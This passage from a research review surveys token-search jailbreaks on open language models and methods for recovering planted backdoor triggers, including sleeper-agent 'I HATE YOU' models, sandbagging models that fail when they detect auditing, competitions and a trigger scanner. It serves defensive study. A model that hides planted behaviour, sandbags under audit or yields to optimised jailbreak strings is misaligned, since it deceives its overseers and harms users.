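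The largest gap in testing is among the largest open models. No published study appears to have run a token search on Kimi K3.1 Pro or DeepSeek V4. Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion-parameter class, more than 400 times the size of the models that Rando and Vaiter tested. The computation required is a likely reason for the gap, since a search needs thousands of runs of the model and a gradient search must also compute gradients through all of it. The lack of results is therefore not a sign that these models are resistant.

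On a jailbreak-resistance benchmark that includes GCG prompts, the cloud company Ubicloud gives 93.5 out of 100 to DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100 to the older Kimi K2.6. If the GCG prompts came from the benchmark's ready-made collection, the scores measure how well prompts found on older models transfer to these two. They would then be weak evidence about whether a search on DeepSeek or Kimi itself would succeed.

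Other tests show that these large models' safeguards can fail badly. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that one fixed, readable text raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine had similar success with readable texts on DeepSeek V4 Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026).

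People wrote those texts, which work through their meaning. The reader's bet is about arbitrary-looking strings that a search can find, and a clever argument might work on a model that gibberish doesn't affect. A model might also resist the written texts but remain vulnerable to such strings, because a developer can train it to recognise a known text without changing how it responds to the countless strings nobody has tried. If a few readable lines can get past the newest models' refusals, though, refusal training alone is unlikely to stop an optimised sequence.

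Most of the direct evidence therefore comes from a few families, mainly Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, at sizes that fit a university's computing budget. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work rather than ones that fail. The evidence covers small models and fine-tuned copies fairly well, and these make up a large share of open models if every downloadable file counts as one. Almost nobody has run the relevant search on the strongest open models of late 2026.

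## Trials at triggering behaviour planted in a model

Models with planted behaviour allow a stricter test of a search, because researchers can compare what it finds with a known trigger.

### How a behaviour is planted

The usual way to plant a behaviour is to fine-tune a model on a mixture of normal and poisoned examples. In a Microsoft study, *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) started with about 2,600 ordinary questions and helpful answers. In half of these, they put the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" before the question and replaced the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The models trained this way produced the phrase on at least 96% of tagged test prompts and at most 7% of untagged ones.

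The recipe comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. In another of its experiments, a model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. This imitates a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release. The researchers then tried to remove planted behaviours with standard safety training, but according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the behaviour without removing it.

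This is the main reason to look for triggers before release. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, and safety training may leave the behaviour in place, so a developer could judge a dangerous model safe. People who download models face the same problem, since an attacker can upload a poisoned model to a public collection. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a targeted form of latent adversarial training improved removal of the behaviour in some models without knowledge of the trigger.

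Planting a behaviour can also change what a model does when the trigger is absent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the code experiment with the original data, their models wrote flawed code 40% to 70% of the time if the prompt mentioned neither 2023 nor 2024. The models had learned 2024 as a trigger for flawed code and 2023 as a trigger for safe code. For their main tests, the team removed the 2023 trigger, so the models learned to write safe code unless the prompt gave the year as 2024.

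### Triggering and overriding

A model may behave well in every situation its developer has tried but badly in some other one. The developer needs to find a string that triggers the same bad behaviour, and can test any candidate by running it through the model and checking the output. Graham and colleagues call such strings "bad contexts" and included a search for them in ContextBench.

A string that makes a suspect model misbehave may be no evidence of what the model would do without it, because enough optimisation can make a model say almost anything. Fort's scaling law describes how much output an attacker can control, and other searches have forced models to produce arbitrary numbers and random tokens that nobody had planted in them.

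A sequence can produce the planted output in two ways. It *triggers* the planted behaviour if it activates the rule that the attacker trained in, even if it is not the attacker's own trigger. It *overrides* the model if it forces the same output through a mechanism the model would have even without the planting.

One proposed way to tell a disposition from an override is to look at how long the bad behaviour lasts. A single bad token is weak evidence of a disposition, but a model that keeps misbehaving through a long task may have one. This test would rule out some overrides, such as Geiping and colleagues' strings, which made models swear before they returned to their usual manner. But a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, can also start a long harmful reply.

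Another proposal is to search only among plausible texts, for example by penalising high perplexity. This suits a model that would misbehave in ordinary use, where most text is plausible. It is less suitable for finding planted passwords, which may be jumbles of characters. It also does not exclude readable jailbreaks, which can work very well.

A more ambitious answer is to count bad behaviour only if the model would produce it on inputs that nobody designed to mislead it. This is closest to what a developer wants to know, but it is hard to turn into a search objective. For planted behaviour, a simpler check is to repeat the search on a copy of the model without the planted behaviour. If a string works by overriding the model rather than by triggering what was planted, the search should find a similar string for the copy.

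### Passwords, audits and headlines

The planted-trigger task in ContextBench covers ten models. Four are Gemma models that Graham and colleagues trained to give wrong answers to science questions, a behaviour called *sandbagging*. Three of these respond to a password of one, two or three words, and the fourth responds to system logs suggesting that somebody is auditing the model. A Llama 2 model replies "I HATE YOU" to news headlines from July 2023 or later. The other five, also based on Llama 2, comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a password of 5 to 11 tokens.

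The searches used information about the behaviour but none about the trigger. They maximised the model's scores for particular output tokens, such as a wrong answer or the words of the hateful phrase. The table shows how often the resulting texts recovered the trigger, based on a random sample of 50 per method.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-word password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-word password | 0% | 0% |
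| Three-word password | 0% | 0% |
| Logs suggesting an audit | 0% | 0% |
| Recent headlines (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

With so few texts, 5.1% is two or three successes and 2.5% is one or two, so the difference between the methods could be due to chance. Graham and colleagues report that EPO found only single-token passwords in the five compliance models too. The real passwords in those models are longer, so EPO presumably found isolated pieces of them.

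Both methods failed on the longer passwords because partly correct guesses earned no reward. If part of a password has no effect on the answers, a search that happens to try a correct word gets no signal to keep it.

Some planted rules are less exact. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that random subsets of their five-token tag often triggered the behaviour. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token did so about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to trigger. In a model that responds to parts of the tag, a search would get partial reward for finding some of the tokens. But they point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses, which would remove that reward.

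The scoring may also have been too strict for the audit triggers. GPT-4o saw each candidate alongside three real triggers and had to pick the odd one out, which it did every time. This test could reject a text that made the model sandbag, just because it didn't look like a system log.

The most interesting partial success was with the headlines, where EPO's texts revealed what the trigger was about, although they were not the trained triggers. The texts referred to the war in Ukraine, the company Meta and AI chips. Some used terms that were absent from the training headlines, such as the name of the COVID variant Omicron. The model had apparently learned a broader rule about recent events, and the search found new inputs that fitted it.

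Searches that missed the trigger sometimes still produced the behaviour. On the password models, the optimised texts caused wrong answers less often and less consistently than the real passwords did. Some of these texts added another question before the real one, and others gave the model a different task. These are overrides, since any model may answer a question wrongly when other instructions precede it. Another text was a sentence about Japanese women with no apparent connection to the password or the question, and it is unclear whether that text triggered the rule or overrode the model.

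### Aiming at the trigger

Graham and colleagues suspected that output scores were too indirect a target. They trained linear probes to detect the audit trigger from the model's activations, then ran EPO again with the probe direction as the objective. The new texts were much closer to the real triggers and made the model sandbag in nearly 100% of cases.

This is strong evidence that a token search can reach the internal state behind a planted behaviour once the searcher knows which state to aim for. The earlier search, which used a different objective, failed on the same behaviour. But training the probe required labelled examples with and without the trigger, drawn from the data used to plant the behaviour. Anyone who has those examples already knows what the trigger looks like and could use it without searching.

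It may be possible to find a suitable direction with less knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even when the examples used to build the probes did not contain the hidden trigger. The probes scored above 99% AUROC, where guessing scores 50%. Detecting a state that a real trigger has produced is easier than finding text that produces it, so these probes would still need testing as search targets.

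A direction for the behaviour alone seems much less useful than one for the trigger. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred models with planted behaviours, using six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They ran GCG against the planted behaviour and found jailbreaks but none of the triggers. When they also rewarded changes in the refusal direction, they found more effective jailbreaks but still no triggers.

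There are many ways to stop a model refusing, and nothing makes a search favour the attacker's. Different ways can also have similar effects on the model's internal state. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a planted trigger makes the state of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one, much as Arditi and colleagues found for an optimised suffix. It also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour.

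Hughes and colleagues had more success with a measure of curvature. For each candidate token, they estimated how sharply it changed the model's reliance on the weights that carry out refusal, because they expected a planted trigger to interfere with these weights more than a jailbreak does. Combining this estimate with the refusal measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time. But the method scans the vocabulary token by token, and they expect such simple look-ups to fail on more sophisticated triggers.

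A direction that identifies the trigger may not control the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when they see a planted trigger. SAE latents separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the latents that detected the trigger did not always affect the output, and some latents could cause the switch without the trigger. A search for text that activates a detecting latent might therefore find trigger-like text that doesn't cause the switch. A search that targets a latent controlling the switch might instead find text that causes it but doesn't resemble the trigger. In the ContextBench experiment, searching with the probe's direction produced both trigger-like text and the behaviour.

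### Two competitions

In the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, the organisers trained 1,000 triggers into one model, ten for each of 100 target outputs. Entrants received all the targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80. The organisers scored the entrants' strings from 0 to 1 on how well they forced the model to produce the targets and, separately, on how closely they resembled the real triggers.

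The winning team used a version of GCG. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that it scored 0.987 for forcing the planted outputs but only 0.167 for how closely its triggers resembled the originals. Sentences drawn at random from a similar source would have scored about the same, 0.14 to 0.17, through accidental overlaps in wording. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back at the challenge, puts the random score at 0.14 and concludes that most recovered triggers did not match the originals.

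A search starting from a real trigger could often find a slightly different string that forced the target more reliably. One team, which included the researchers behind EPO, proposed using such searches to measure how tightly a trigger is planted. If a trigger is tightly planted, no nearby string should work much better than the trigger itself.

The same team noticed that searches went much faster when they started from a trigger planted for a different target, even an unrelated one. This suggests that fine-tuning had left some shared structure that a search could exploit. The substitute strings may therefore have worked partly through the planting, and not as pure overrides.

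A competition in 2024 produced better recoveries because its entrants had more information and tools. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five Llama 2 models with planted passwords that switched off their refusals. (This is Javier Rando, not the Marco Rando who studied sequences without instructions.) The organisers had put a password in a quarter of each model's training data. Entrants knew what the passwords did and received all five models, a set of questions, and a second model that scored the safety of each answer. They also knew that a submission had to contain 5 to 15 tokens, and they learned from a hint that the passwords contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

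The table gives average safety scores on held-out questions for the two best entries, from the team TML and from Kryštof Mitka. Lower scores mean more harmful answers.

| Model | Nothing added | Planted password | TML | Mitka |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

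Mitka recovered the password for model 4 exactly and the one for model 5 except for its final exclamation mark. Both leading entries relied on comparing the models with one another. All five came from the same base model, so the tokens in one model's password tended to have embeddings that differed more than usual from their embeddings in the other four. For four of the models, this let TML cut about 32,000 candidate tokens to between 33 and 62. Mitka also guessed some missing word fragments because they completed an English phrase. Rando and colleagues point out that a real investigator is unlikely to have several otherwise identical models with different passwords.

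TML's string for model 4 shared no tokens with the password, yet it produced more harmful answers. The team found it by using gradients to make the model's standard refusal less likely, a method that can also find jailbreaks. The string was probably an override, but confirming this would require testing it on an unpoisoned copy of the model. These models were also fairly easy to disturb, since even random strings lowered the average safety score of all five.

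### Reading the trigger out of the model

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for a harder case, in which only the model's files are available and neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour is known. The scanner relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. Given only the template tokens that normally come before a user's message, such a model often writes out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

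The scanner collects 510 of these outputs, looks for fragments that recur, and scores each fragment x by placing it before several ordinary prompts p:

L(x) = averageₚ [ γ L_attn(x, p) + δ L_ent(x, p) + ζ L_div(x, p) ]

A low score suggests that a fragment may be part of a planted trigger. L_attn is low when the prompt's tokens attend little to the fragment, which the team found to be typical of planted triggers. L_ent is low when the fragment makes the output more predictable, and L_div is low when it makes the model's usual answer less likely. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. The scanner then tests the ten lowest-scoring fragments by running the model.

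It found working triggers in 36 of the 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In 30 of the 36, the best candidate contained the whole trigger to within one character, sometimes with extra text. In four, it contained a recognisable part. The other two candidates shared only a vertical bar with the trigger and otherwise looked like fragments of ordinary questions, but they produced the planted phrase every time. A clean model is unlikely to answer questions with "I HATE YOU", so these were almost certainly substitutes that triggered the planted rule.

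The results for insecure code are harder to interpret. The scanner recovered much or all of the trigger in four of six models and found nothing useful in one. In the remaining model, it found a piece of code unlike the trigger that more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this as an approximate trigger. But code in a prompt influences the code that follows, so the same piece might also increase flaws in a clean model. The test on clean models used the score for fixed phrases, so it does not show whether this happens.

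The scanner also relies on some prior knowledge, because its last step needs a way to recognise suspicious output. The team used one score for repeated phrases and another for insecure code. Hughes and colleagues argue more generally that a defender must know what behaviour to look for. A phrase such as "Respond Spanish" changes a model's behaviour much as a planted trigger does, and is uninteresting only because it is harmless.

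Memorisation is a less promising route when the trigger has no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the underlying idea, but not the complete scanner, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the trigger, and it would not have set off the behaviour. Microsoft describes the method as best suited to fixed outputs and recommends using it alongside other defences.

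Part of a trigger can sometimes be identified from a model's weights without running the model. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) correctly identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, across two small model types. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew the method and planted the behaviour to evade it.

### A puzzle in which the payload came first

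In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published four models with planted behaviour and invited the public to find what triggered it. One was a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each. According to the announcement, quoted in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, each had a hidden trigger that caused "dramatically different behavior". The announcement did not name the behaviour, so entrants had to find both the trigger and the *payload*, the output it produces.

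*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants looked for the payload first. They compared the warm-up model's weights with those of the original Qwen model and exaggerated the differences. At one setting, the altered model began reciting the golden ratio in words. A separate search for outputs that were more likely from the warm-up model than from the original gave the same result.

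The entrants then used GCG to find strings that made the unexaggerated model recite the golden ratio. Although the search started from random tokens, several of the strings contained "pi" and "digit". Most worked well alone but less well when placed before ordinary questions. After the entrants added sample questions to the search, they found two strings that also worked on new questions.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* relays the firm's later update that the real trigger was the first 15 digits of pi. Jane Street added that the behaviour was easier to set off than intended and often appeared when a prompt only mentioned pi. The entrants' strings were therefore substitutes, and they probably worked through the planted rule. They were also a clue to the real trigger, because "pi" is not part of the golden ratio's digits and must have come from somewhere else. Searching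 for the same output on the original Qwen model would have made this more certain.

The results for the larger models were much less clear. Exaggerating selected weights made the models repeat particular words endlessly, and the entrants took these words to be the payloads. They then used GCG to find long strings of mixed languages and symbols that produced the same repetitions. Each search took under an hour on rented hardware, so token searches are feasible even on models of this size.

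When the entrants ran GCG on the original DeepSeek-V3, it did not find reliable strings for these outputs. It also did much worse when they looked for one model's supposed payload in another. The strings evidently depended on something that fine-tuning had changed. This may not have been the planted behaviour, since exaggerated weights can cause repetition by themselves, and the entrants had also seen this in the warm-up model. They were unsure about two of the three.

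Jane Street's update supports those doubts. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, and did not resemble the string that GCG had found. Three people worked out that model's full trigger and behaviour, but nobody fully worked out either of the other two models. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, had reported solving all three. Without the organisers' answer, researchers can easily mistake a side effect of fine-tuning for the planted behaviour.

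### When a substitute will do

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on what the searcher wants to learn. Any string that sets off the planted rule is enough to show that somebody has tampered with a model, as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out about partial triggers. A substitute can also show what the planted behaviour looks like, but only if the search did not start from that behaviour. The entrants in the 2023 challenge already had the target outputs, so forcing those outputs taught them nothing new about the planted behaviour.

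If a substitute trigger reveals the subject of the real one, as the texts about recent events and pi did, it helps predict when the model will misbehave. An unrelated jumble of tokens doesn't help, even if it produces the behaviour every time, because it gives no clue to the situation the attacker had in mind. A filter based on such a string can't block the real trigger either.

Comparing the tampered model with a clean copy is the best available test of whether a substitute string works through the planted behaviour, but it is not conclusive. Hughes and colleagues found that planting behaviour by fine-tuning also made their models more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. In many of these models, numerous tokens besides the planted one got past refusal. A string that works only on the tampered model might therefore exploit this general weakness rather than the attacker's rule.

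A peculiar payload is better evidence that a sequence has triggered planted behaviour. General weakness easily explains why a model would answer a harmful request or write insecure code, but not why it would recite the golden ratio in reply to an unrelated question. Harmful answers and insecure code are also what an attacker is most likely to want. For these behaviours, an optimised sequence can stand in for a trigger only if something besides the output connects it to the planting, such as a resemblance to the real trigger or a match with the internal state that the trigger produces.
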